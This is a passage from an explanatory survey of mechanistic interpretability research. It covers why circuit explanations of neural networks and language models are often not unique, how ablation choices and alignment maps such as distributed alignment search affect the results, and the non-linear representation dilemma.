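The 45,500 combinations are not all rival theories, partly because a single pathway can produce many circuits. If a circuit is perfect and ten other connections have no effect on its output, adding any selection of the ten gives another perfect circuit, for a total of 1,024 that all contain the same working part.

Interpretations can also differ only in their labels. A unit's activations don't determine whether a high value stands for 1 or 0, and swapping its labels turns an AND gate into a NAND gate. There are $2^6 = 64$ ways to label six hidden units, so a count that treats each labelling as a separate interpretation can be up to 64 times too large.

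A harder case is a network that computes XOR with three hidden units, from *Paper Spotlight*, a 2025 blog post about the experiments. The activations are almost exactly 0 or 1:

$$h_1 = x_1, \qquad h_2 = x_2, \qquad h_3 = x_1 \text{ AND } x_2.$$

The output is 1 if $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$ is greater than $\tfrac{1}{2}$. In the post, two students interpret this network. Alice defines $a_1 = h_1 - h_3$ and $a_2 = h_2 - h_3$. On ordinary inputs, $a_1$ means "$x_1$ but not $x_2$" and $a_2$ means "$x_2$ but not $x_1$", and the output is $a_1$ OR $a_2$. Bob defines $b_1 = 1 - h_3$, the NAND of the inputs, and $b_2 = h_1 + h_2 - h_3$, their OR, so the output is $b_1$ AND $b_2$.

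According to the post, both are correct and yet inconsistent, since the output unit is an OR gate for Alice and an AND gate for Bob. But the two sets of variables always satisfy

$$b_1 + b_2 = a_1 + a_2 + 1.$$

Alice's gate gives 1 when $a_1 + a_2 > \tfrac{1}{2}$, and Bob's gives 1 when $b_1 + b_2 > \tfrac{3}{2}$. These conditions are equivalent whatever values an experimenter gives the hidden units, so no intervention on those units can show that one student is right and the other wrong. At most, one account covers a case that the other leaves undefined. For example, setting $h_1$ and $h_2$ to 1 and $h_3$ to 0 makes both of Alice's variables 1, and she correctly predicts an output of 1, but it makes Bob's $b_2$ equal to 2, which is not a value a logic gate can take.

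Other pairs of interpretations do conflict. The consistency test checks only the combinations of values that occur on ordinary inputs. If the two units that feed a third always have the same value, the third passes the test under any of the four rules from the example with $h_1$ and $h_2$, although intervening on just one of the two can distinguish the rules. The average of 535.8 interpretations therefore comes from a test that does not intervene on the units whose gates are in question. The algorithm-first test does intervene, so the 159 mappings are stronger evidence that explanations are not unique.

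In language models, too, circuits with different structures may do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. The task was to copy a token (a word or piece of a word) that had appeared earlier in a sequence. They extracted 75 circuits, using rare tokens for some and common ones for others. Circuits for different frequency ranges differed in structure, but connections that appeared only in the circuits for one range also improved performance in the others. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the frequency ranges shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between frequency ranges also showed that the internal representations were interchangeable.

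To check whether these tests can detect real differences, Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and another that required ignoring the prompt and using a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six of the models, and the tests detected this. Still, the result doesn't hold for every set of circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the circuits researchers would get by varying seven defensible choices in the analysis were not functionally interchangeable. Because a difference in structure is not enough to show that two circuits conflict, each case has to be tested.

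### What happens to the parts outside the circuit

The number of perfect circuits also depends on what the experimenter does with the rest of the network. Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit with everything else removed. The four rules for $h_1$ and $h_2$ show why this matters. Both units copy the input $x$, and a circuit is perfect if the output still equals $x$ when the units outside it are ablated. The smallest perfect circuits are:

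| Rule for the output | Ablated unit set to 0 | Ablated unit set to 1 | Ablated unit patched from the opposite input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | $h_1$ | $h_1$ | $h_1$ |
| $h_2$ | $h_2$ | $h_2$ | $h_2$ |
| $h_1$ AND $h_2$ | Both units | Either unit alone | Both units |
| $h_1$ OR $h_2$ | Either unit alone | Both units | Both units |

If the rule is OR, setting the ablated unit to 0 produces two rival circuits, but setting it to 1 produces only one. If the rule is AND, 0 produces one circuit and 1 produces two. Patching always gives the ablated unit the wrong value for the current input, and each rule then has a single smallest circuit. So some of the non-uniqueness in this example comes from the choice of ablation.

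The same choice has large effects in GPT-2. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined ACDC, an automated method that goes through a model's connections and removes those that have little effect on the output. They varied the order in which ACDC considers the attention heads within a layer, which should not matter, and ran it on the names task. When they replaced the values of removed connections with values from another prompt, 174 of the 608 connections that appeared in any run appeared in every run (29%). When they set removed connections to zero, only 4% appeared in every run, and the average circuit was about six times as large.

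Setting activations to zero can also make neurons look relevant for the wrong reason. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Zeroing them reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant that the model relied on. The experiment gave no evidence that the neurons carried information about any particular city.

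*Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a 2024 study, identifies six ways such ablation experiments commonly vary. Using three published circuits, it shows that the scores are highly sensitive to these details. For example, Wang and colleagues' circuit accounts for 87% of the full model's margin between the two names under their original procedure. A figure like this is hard to interpret without knowing the procedure.

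### Choosing the sparsest circuit

Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts eliminates circuits that contain idle connections, but it can leave a tie and rule out the correct circuit. If the rule is OR and ablated units are set to 0, the sparsest circuits are $h_1$ alone and $h_2$ alone. Both misrepresent the network, which uses both units.

Ties also occur in trained networks. The LessWrong series "Which Circuit is it?" repeated the search on a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of two units each. Several circuits were perfect, and some had the same number of connections but different wiring. Many did not contain one another, so they had no smallest circuit in common.

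Finding the sparsest circuit in a large model may be infeasible. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in 2025 that finding minimal circuits is computationally intractable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* cites this result as its reason for not requiring circuits to be minimal. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 possible connections between components, and the number of ways to choose among them has nearly 10,000 digits. Practical methods therefore search for a circuit that is small enough, and different runs may find different circuits. The size of the smallest circuit is also not determined by the task alone, since He and colleagues found that it varied among equally accurate networks.

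Chen and colleagues pursued sparsity further than most, with mixed results. They looked for connections that appeared in many independently found circuits for the names task, and narrowed these to three. The three form a path from the input through the first layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each position separately) and one attention head to the output. With every other connection set to zero, this path chose the right name 86.7% of the time.

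None of the three connections is indispensable, since removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher. But removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%, which is worse than guessing between the two names. The OR rule gives a similar pattern.

Chen and colleagues also searched for circuits that contained none of the three connections. They found none with an accuracy above 80% on the whole task, but they did find good ones when they split the task by whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening pair. They conclude that the core only seems indispensable because the task combines two kinds of sentence. That may be right, but every good circuit they found for the original task used at least one of the three connections. Although the circuit is not identifiable, the weaker claim that every good circuit uses at least one of these connections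 might be, if it also holds for the circuits that nobody has found.

### Breaking ties by intervention

The LessWrong series uses progressively stronger tests to try to choose between tied circuits. It concentrates on circuits 34 and 44, which both reproduce XOR perfectly. Neither noisy inputs nor unusual ones such as (0, 10), which should be treated like (0, 1), clearly separated the two. When the author trained the network without noise, the tests did show differences, but they favored different circuits. Circuit 44 performed better under noise than a third circuit, number 47, but worse on the unusual inputs.

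Interventions helped more. One test changes a unit that the circuit shares with the full network and compares how the two outputs respond. With values from the unit's normal range, circuit 34 tracked the full network slightly better than circuit 44 did. Extreme values were less useful because they pushed the units to the limits of their range, where most circuits behave alike.

Another test changes units outside the circuit, which should make no difference if the circuit is the whole explanation. Setting these units to normal values had little effect, but extreme values caused every circuit to fail. Either every circuit was incomplete, or the extreme values made the network behave in ways the circuits were never meant to explain.

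*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post in the series, treats the whole circuit as one component and patches between a clean run and a corrupted one. It scores each circuit on four questions:

- *Sufficiency*: do the circuit's clean activations restore the clean output in a corrupted run?
- *Necessity*: do its corrupted activations spoil the output of a clean run?
- *Completeness*: do the clean activations of everything outside the circuit fail to restore the output?
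- *Independence*: does the clean output survive when everything outside the circuit is corrupted?

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only circuit 34 had the highest scores for both completeness and independence, the two measures that concern the rest of the network. The OR rule shows why these measures are useful. The circuit with only $h_1$ appears to work when $h_2$ is set to zero, but it fails on completeness because a clean $h_2$ is enough to restore an output of 1 even when $h_1$ is corrupted.

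However, completeness favours larger circuits. The full network counts as perfectly complete because nothing lies outside it, so one still has to decide how much completeness to give up for a smaller explanation. The tests also identified only which units belong to the circuit. Several versions of Circuit 34 have the same units but different connections between them, and all had the same scores. The next step proposed in the series is to look at the weights instead of the activations.

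### From toy networks to language models

Toy networks are small enough to search completely, but they could be unrepresentative. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, whose circuits are also a different kind from those in language models. Chen and colleagues therefore searched GPT-2. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its connections. On the names task, this gave two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both with 100% accuracy. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. Eight other benchmark tasks gave similar results, with overlaps between 5% and 11%.

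Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains multiple mechanisms, each able to perform the task independently. One of their controls makes this doubtful. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though this removed only the 96 connections of the second circuit that the two share. If the second circuit were independent, it should still have worked. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

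How much the circuits differ also depends on how strict the criterion is. In these experiments, a circuit succeeds if it ranks the right name above the wrong one. Chen and colleagues also used Edge Pruning, which can search either for circuits that get the name right or for circuits that match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word. The least similar pair of circuits shared only 6% of their connections under the looser goal and 34% under the stricter one. Requiring a circuit to reproduce more of the model's behaviour therefore narrows the range of possible circuits, but still leaves more than one.

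In Chen and colleagues' theoretical explanation for the many circuits, a model's decision depends, at least approximately, on a sum of contributions from its connections. Even 40 contributions have more than a trillion subsets, whose sums all lie in a limited range, so many of the sums must nearly coincide. If the model favours the right answer by a comfortable margin, subsets with nearly the same sum give the same answer. Chen and colleagues prove that under mild assumptions there are always several circuits with little overlap that match the model's behaviour. In an ordinary run, the model adds up all the contributions, so on this account the circuits look more like different partial sums of one computation than like competing mechanisms.

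Yavuz applies exhaustive testing to language models by limiting it to a small group of neurons. The experiments use two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched them with their activations from the question about the first step. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching random neurons never had this effect.

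Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested them all. Changing the answer rarely required all twelve neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed it had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only modestly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where the preference was strong. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirmation. If it holds, it fits Chen and colleagues' findings, since there are more ways to change an answer when the model favours it less.

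These experiments confirm that non-uniqueness also occurs outside toy networks, but the large counts from toy networks can't be applied there directly. Those counts include every explanation in a complete list, whereas Yavuz counts subsets of neurons selected for their effect, and Chen and colleagues count only what their searches find. A search that returns the same circuit every time would not prove that the circuit is unique.

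### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

If a network has many acceptable interpretations, perhaps researchers should ask a question that doesn't require choosing one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva ask whether two networks share an interpretation, which they call interpretive equivalence. Two interpretations are equivalent if they correctly describe the same networks, which are called their implementations.

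To test whether two networks share an interpretation, Sun and Toneva first generate variants of each network by changing components that have no causal role in the behaviour, which should preserve the original interpretation. They then measure how close two networks are by how well a linear function maps the internal activations of one to those of the other. If two networks share an interpretation, the first should, on average, be as close to the second as to its own variants. The score, called congruity, is 1 when the networks are indistinguishable by this comparison and 0 when each network is always closer to its own variants.

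To test the method on a task with known answers, they wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and the other two count to detect duplicates. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. The sorting networks averaged 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with the counting networks, so the score also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

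Earlier researchers had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit on the names task and that the Pythia models share a different one. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. An explanation of a small Pythia model might therefore also apply to one many times its size, which would save work.

Sun and Toneva also prove how far similar activations can establish a shared interpretation. Let $d_{\text{repr}}$ be the distance between two networks' activations and $d_{\text{interp}}$ the distance between the sets of implementations of their interpretations. Leaving out terms for approximation error, their bounds are

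$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}}}{L+1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; d_{\text{repr}} + \kappa_1 + \kappa_2.$$

Here $L$ limits how much a small change in a circuit can change the activations. Each $\kappa$ is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. The first inequality means that networks with very different activations cannot have nearly equivalent interpretations unless $L$ is large. The second means that similar activations indicate similar interpretations only if $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are small. A vague interpretation fits many different networks, which makes its $\kappa$ large and the guarantee weak.

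The method does not entirely avoid the problem of choosing a circuit. Sun and Toneva produced variants of GPT-2 and Pythia by altering the components outside the circuits that other researchers had published. If another circuit explains the behaviour equally well, some of those components may belong to it, and altering them could change the mechanism that the variants were supposed to preserve.

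## When any invertible map may link the network to an algorithm

Méloux and colleagues could try every place where an algorithm's variable might sit because their networks had only a handful of units. A language model has too many places to try, so researchers train a function, called an alignment map, to locate the variable. The result depends on how freely the map may rearrange the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel, proves that if any invertible map is allowed, a suitable one exists for practically any algorithm, whether or not the network uses that algorithm.

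### Distributed alignment search

Early tests of causal abstraction matched each variable with particular neurons. But a network may spread one piece of information over many neurons and use each neuron for several purposes. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which can match a variable with a combination of neurons.

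The researcher starts by choosing an algorithm. One candidate for the names task has a single internal variable, the order of the names. If A is the first name in the sentence and B is the second, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to Mary" has the pattern ABBA. If Mary gave the drink to John instead, the pattern would be ABAB. The algorithm works out the pattern from the unfinished sentence, then outputs A for ABBA and B for ABAB.

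The researcher also picks a layer and the number of coordinates, $k$, that will stand for the variable. The alignment map $\phi$ turns the layer's activations $h$ into an equally long list of new coordinates, $\phi(h)$. The first $k$ stand for the pattern and the others for everything else. To change the pattern, the researcher runs the network on two sentences, a base and a source, and combines the results:

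$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{first } k \text{ coordinates of } \phi(h_{\text{source}}),\ \text{the rest of } \phi(h_{\text{base}})\big).$$

The remaining layers then run on $h'$. Suppose the base is the sentence about Mary and John, and the source is "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave a ball to", whose pattern is ABAB. Given the names Mary and John and the pattern ABAB, the algorithm outputs "John", so the network should do the same.

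At first it usually won't, because $\phi$ starts out arbitrary. Training adjusts $\phi$ step by step to make the algorithm's answer more probable over many pairs of sentences. In symbols, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum \log p_\phi(y_{\text{alg}} \mid x_{\text{base}}, x_{\text{source}}),$$

where $y_{\text{alg}}$ is the algorithm's output after the swap and $p_\phi$ is the probability that the network gives it. The network's own weights stay fixed. The final score is the interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that were not part of the training.

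In the original method, $\phi$ is a rotation, which turns the coordinate axes without stretching anything. To intervene, one rotates both states, swaps the chosen coordinates and rotates back, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* describes. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) added a way to learn how many coordinates to swap. Rotations remain in use, for example in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS more generally, with a learnable invertible function in place of the rotation.

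Even in the first experiments, a perfect score could leave it unclear what the activations represented. The 2023 paper found a perfect alignment for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". But the activations that represented this relation could be split into parts that represented the individual words.

### Interventions that inputs can produce

The strict definition of causal abstraction covers every possible intervention on the algorithm. DAS tests fewer, because it only inserts values that come from another run. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* calls such interventions input-restricted and defines them recursively. A value is allowed if the network computes it on some input, either in an ordinary run or in a run that already contains allowed interventions. For example, one may set the pattern coordinates to their values on the sentence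 about Anna and Tom. One may also swap a value in an early layer, record what a later layer then computes, and insert that into a third run. But one may not set a coordinate to 17 if no such run produces 17.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines a similar notion, interchange abstraction, because researchers may be able to check the condition only on values that the network itself produces, rather than on arbitrary values.

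The restriction applies to each inserted part but not to their combination, and the theorem depends on this difference. The first $k$ coordinates come from one sentence and the rest from another, so the network may never reach the combined state by itself.

### The theorem

Theorem 1 of *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* concerns any algorithm and any network that together meet five assumptions:

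1. *Countable inputs*: one could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ended.
2. *Injectivity*: two different inputs never lead to the same state in any layer, so no layer loses information.
3. *Surjectivity*: in every layer, each possible output has at least one state that produces it, without a tie for first place.
4. *Matching order*: the network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
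5. *Competence*: the network performs the task correctly on every input.

Under these assumptions, there is an invertible map for each layer such that every input-restricted intervention produces the output the algorithm predicts, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Texts are finite strings of tokens, so there are countably many of them. An appendix proves that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is injective with probability 1 when its weights are random. Two given inputs can collide only if some weight takes one exact value, which has probability zero, and since there are countably many pairs of inputs, the probability that any pair collides is also zero. The proof ignores the rounding of numbers in a computer. Surjectivity can fail, because some language models can never rank certain tokens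 first, but that seems to be rare.

None of the five assumptions concerns how the network arrives at its answers. If two algorithms perform the same task and the network is large enough for both, the theorem applies to both.

### How the proof builds the map

A toy network with six hidden states shows the main idea. Its input $x$ is 0 or 1, and it outputs $x$. Its hidden layer is in state $a$ on input 0 and state $b$ on input 1. Ordinary runs never reach the other four states, but an experimenter could put the network in them. It would then output 0 from states $c$ and $d$, and 1 from states $e$ and $f$.

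An alignment map gives each state a two-digit label. The first digit stands for a variable $v$ and the second for everything else. Suppose the map labels $a$, the state on input 0, as 00 and $b$, the state on input 1, as 11. Running the network on input 0 and swapping in the first digit from input 1 gives the label 10. The opposite swap gives 01. No ordinary run has either label, so the analyst can choose which states they belong to.

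Suppose that the algorithm copies $x$ into $v$ and computes its output from $v$ and $x$. There are four rules it could use, the same ones as in the example with $h_1$ and $h_2$:

| Algorithm's output | Required output for 10 | Required output for 01 | State labelled 10 | State labelled 01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 1 | 0 | $e$ | $c$ |
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | $c$ | $e$ |
| $v$ AND $x$ | 0 | 0 | $c$ | $d$ |
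| $v$ OR $x$ | 1 | 1 | $e$ | $f$ |

Every row is an invertible map, since the two leftover states can take labels, such as 20 and 21, that no swap produces. Each algorithm is 100% accurate under its own map. In the earlier example, we could distinguish the rules by ablation because setting $h_1$ to 0 had a fixed meaning. Here the meaning of setting $v$ depends on the map, which the analyst chooses to get the required output. All four algorithms are therefore in one equivalence class.

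For a real network, the proof applies the same construction to each layer in order. Before anyone intervenes on a layer, it can reach only countably many states, because the inputs and the allowed interventions on earlier layers are countable. The map gives each of these states coordinates such that any single coordinate identifies the whole state. For example, it could send the first state to $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$ and the second to $(2, 2, \ldots, 2)$. By injectivity, the state determines the input and any earlier swaps, so every coordinate determines the value of every variable the algorithm has computed so far.

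A swap now produces a mixture such as $(7, 3)$, in which the variable's coordinate comes from the seventh state and the spare coordinate from the third. The 7 gives the variable's new value and the 3 identifies the base input, which together determine what the algorithm should output. Every layer needs a spare neuron because a swap could otherwise erase the record of the base input.

The last step is to find a state for $(7, 3)$ to stand for. By surjectivity, at least one state produces the required output. Since that output scores strictly higher than every other and the network is continuous, all states close enough to this one produce it too. There are uncountably many such states, and uncountably many remain after removing the countably many that the layer reaches without a swap. Only countably many mixtures need states, so each can have its own state that gives the right output, and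 the map stays invertible.

Competence is needed for runs without a swap. In those, $\phi^{-1}$ simply undoes $\phi$, so the map cannot correct a wrong answer.

The finished map is in effect a lookup table that contains the algorithm's answers. It closely resembles the circular rule that Jørgensen and colleagues describe, which used an action's result to decide which intervention the action counted as.

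A far simpler map can also change which algorithm a system seems to run. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with four binary inputs. One internal variable, $D_1$, records whether the first two inputs are equal. Another, $D_2$, is computed directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it, so $D_1$ has no effect on the output. The example then keeps $D_1$ but replaces $D_2$ with a variable that records whether $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal. This change is invertible, and the new variable records whether the last two inputs are equal. In the new description, the system compares each pair of inputs and then compares the two results. Setting the first comparison now means changing both $D_1$ and $D_2$ in the original system, so $D_1$ appears to help produce the output.

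### Experiments on small networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that training can find it. To test whether training can, the four researchers compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activations as they are, so each variable must correspond to particular neurons. The linear map is a rotation (or a rotation with a reflection), as in the original DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible network, whose layers can be run backwards exactly.

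The first task came from the original DAS experiments. The input consists of four short lists of numbers, $x_1$ to $x_4$, and the network must compute

$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4),$$

which is true if both pairs match or neither does. A network with three hidden layers of 16 units learned this with over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, algorithms that compute the equality of one or both pairs as an intermediate step fitted the early layers well but the third layer much worse. A researcher might conclude that the network no longer holds these variables by the third layer. With non-linear maps, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and the evidence for that conclusion disappeared.

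The most complex non-linear maps also reached over 80%, in the best of five runs, on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Guessing would give about 50%.

One algorithm, which stores a copy of $x_1$ and does everything else in a single step, stayed near 50% accuracy with all three kinds of map. Follow-up experiments suggested that the non-linear map was too small. It could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million its training accuracy did not exceed 55%. The hidden states still distinguished the inputs, since no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same state. But in the third layer, states with the same values for both equalities could be as little as 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for states with different values, so a map that recovers $x_1$ has to magnify very small differences.

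In these tests nobody knew which algorithm the network really used. An additional experiment removed this uncertainty by training networks to use a particular one. The task has six lists and two natural algorithms, which always give the same answer:

- *OR last*: compute "$x_1 = x_2$ and $x_3 = x_4$" and "$x_3 = x_4$ and $x_5 = x_6$", then check whether at least one is true.
- *AND last*: compute "$x_3 = x_4$" and "$x_1 = x_2$ or $x_5 = x_6$", then check whether both are true.

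The training forced the second layer to hold the intermediate variables of one algorithm. The researchers then tested both algorithms on that layer:

| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Algorithm tested | Accuracy with identity and linear maps | Accuracy with non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR last | OR last | About 100% | Nearly 100% |
| OR last | AND last | About 75% | Nearly 100% |
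| AND last | AND last | About 100% | About 100% |
| AND last | OR last | About 65% | About 100% |

The simpler maps identified the right algorithm both times, but the non-linear maps could not. This is stronger evidence than the results on random networks, because it shows that a more powerful map can hide a difference that a weaker one detects. The comparison somewhat favours the simpler maps, since training put the variables in particular neurons, where those maps search for them.

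### Language models that cannot do the task

The researchers also tested the pattern algorithm for the names task on four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps on the middle layer, the algorithm perfectly fitted randomly initialised models of all four sizes. It also fitted the two smaller models after training, though less well than before.

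The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes a network that performs the task. The proof suggests why the result holds anyway. The network's ability to perform the task matters only in runs without a swap, but the accuracy score is based on runs with a swap. In runs with a swap, the map can send the combined state to one from which the network outputs the right answer. A perfect score therefore doesn't even show that the network can do what the algorithm does.

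The 410-million-parameter model started to master the task after about 3,000 steps of training. A non-linear map with eight layers had nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, even before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached that accuracy only later in training, and linear maps came close only at the end, roughly in line with the model's own performance.

A low score can also mislead. One map made no progress between training steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then improved suddenly, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that the algorithm did not fit. The researchers repeated the experiment on five versions of the 410-million-parameter model, each trained from a different random start, and the search failed on one version that had learned the task. They suspect they had not trained the map well enough.

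### A map that exists may not generalise

The map in the proof must encode the correct answer for every possible combination of inputs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* describes this as an extreme form of overfitting, and acknowledges that the theorem does not guarantee that training can find such a map from limited data or that the map will work on new inputs.

In the main tests on Pythia, the training and test data shared names but no sentences, and the non-linear map scored perfectly on the randomly initialised model. When the test sentences used entirely new names, it failed on that model. On the trained model, it still had perfect accuracy, and the linear map did reasonably well. The perfect score on the random model therefore probably depended on the particular names the map had seen in training.

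This gives researchers a useful test, but only if the test inputs differ from the training inputs in some way that matters to the algorithm, as new names do. Unseen examples drawn in the same way as the training data are not enough, because the maps that failed to distinguish OR last from AND last were also scored on such examples. However, the new names only revealed that a network had learned nothing. Nobody has shown that they would also distinguish two rival algorithms in a network that has learned the task.

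Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best place to look for an answer. They also note that the problem is older than neural networks. Some early philosophers of mind held that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states so that the transitions match. Critics replied that such mappings are too easy to find. David Chalmers then proposed a stricter condition, that the system must divide into parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. Causal abstraction is a precise version of this idea, but the theorem shows that it also becomes trivial if the analyst may divide the system into parts in any way.

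### What linear maps assume

The simplest remedy is to forbid non-linear maps. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) does so explicitly, on the grounds that a successful non-linear alignment is weaker evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

It is easy to see how a rotation limits the analyst. Swapping coordinates after a rotation amounts to

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}),$$

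where $P$ keeps the part of the difference that lies in the chosen subspace and discards the rest. The analyst chooses the subspace, but the two runs determine what is added. A lookup table of answers is impossible, because the same $P$ has to work for every pair of inputs.

Allowing only linear maps makes sense if networks store each variable in its own linear subspace, as the linear representation hypothesis claims. If the hypothesis is false for some variable, a linear search can miss that variable even though the network uses it. There is evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis. Researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, and that some recurrent networks (which process a sequence one step at a time) store sequences non-linearly. The circle may still be consistent with the hypothesis, since it fits in a two-dimensional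 subspace that a rotation can find, but other variables may not fit in such a subspace.

This is the dilemma in the paper's title. With linear maps, the result depends on an assumption about how the network stores information, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Without that assumption, nearly every algorithm passes.

### Linear maps can also connect unrelated things

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps are not entirely safe either. They imagine a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are", and add a neuron that records whether the sentence's subject is masculine ($-1$) or feminine ($+1$). The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything.

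Let $g$ be the value of this neuron and $n$ the model's activation along a direction that controls the verb, which is plural when $n$ is positive. Suppose that $n = -\tfrac12$ for two sentences with singular subjects, "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one new coordinate is $(g + n)/\sqrt{2}$. Swapping this coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's raises $g$ from $-1$ to 0 and $n$ from $-\tfrac12$ to $+\tfrac12$, so the verb becomes plural. It looks as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb's number, although by construction it does not.

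Other invertible linear maps, which can stretch and skew the axes as well as turn them, make this easier. With one swapped coordinate, such a map gives

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + a\,\big(b \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big), \qquad a \cdot b = 1.$$

The analyst measures the difference between the two runs along $b$ and makes the change along $a$. These directions are the same for a rotation but can differ for a general linear map, so the analyst can measure one thing and change another. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs, another steers the output, and the inputs form tight enough clusters. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. They call such a false variable a parasite feature.

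They found such features in real models with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, they could make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. This is harmless in itself, as no one would propose that rule. Their second case is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed the variable involved. In two-digit addition, an algorithm might record whether to carry a 1. If the carry value in 27 + 64 is replaced with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, the answer should change from 91 to 81. They could not find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B with rotations, but they could with the more flexible maps.

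To check whether the model used the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found, Sutter and colleagues removed it. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at about 99.1%. They could also make the same carry signal change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition requires. Together, these results show that a high score for this map was weak evidence that the model uses a carry variable. Neither result proves that the model has no such variable, because models can compensate for missing parts and the variable might exist in a non-linear form.

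Another check compares the direction that separated the inputs with the direction that changed the output. In both suspicious cases, the two were perpendicular. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does perform, they could be lined up. The definition of a parasite feature is still partly informal, because it requires the two directions to be causally independent, and Sutter and colleagues offer only sufficient conditions for that. A related worry, that swaps may work by activating normally dormant pathways, has led to a separate dispute.

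### How powerful should the map be?

Interpretability researchers had a similar argument about probes. A probe is a small model trained to predict some variable, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If a simple probe succeeds, the activations probably contain the information in an accessible form. A powerful probe may succeed because it has learned to compute the variable itself, or has memorised the answers. But a simple probe may miss information that the network stores in a complicated way.

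Researchers proposed several solutions. Some measured how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels and took that into account. Others reported the probe's complexity alongside its accuracy, or measured how concisely the data could be described using the probe. None of these solved the problem. Causal methods seemed to avoid it, since they test whether changing the activations changes the network's behaviour. But when the alignment map is trainable, it is again unclear how much of the result comes from the network and how much from the map.

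The parallel suggests that some of the old solutions could be reused. Researchers could adapt the memorisation test by training the same kind of map on a network with random weights, or for an algorithm that the network is known not to use. If the map scores just as well there, the original score is little evidence that the network uses the proposed algorithm. Similarly, instead of reporting complexity, they could report the accuracy for a range of maps, from the identity to the most powerful, as in the experiments on Pythia.

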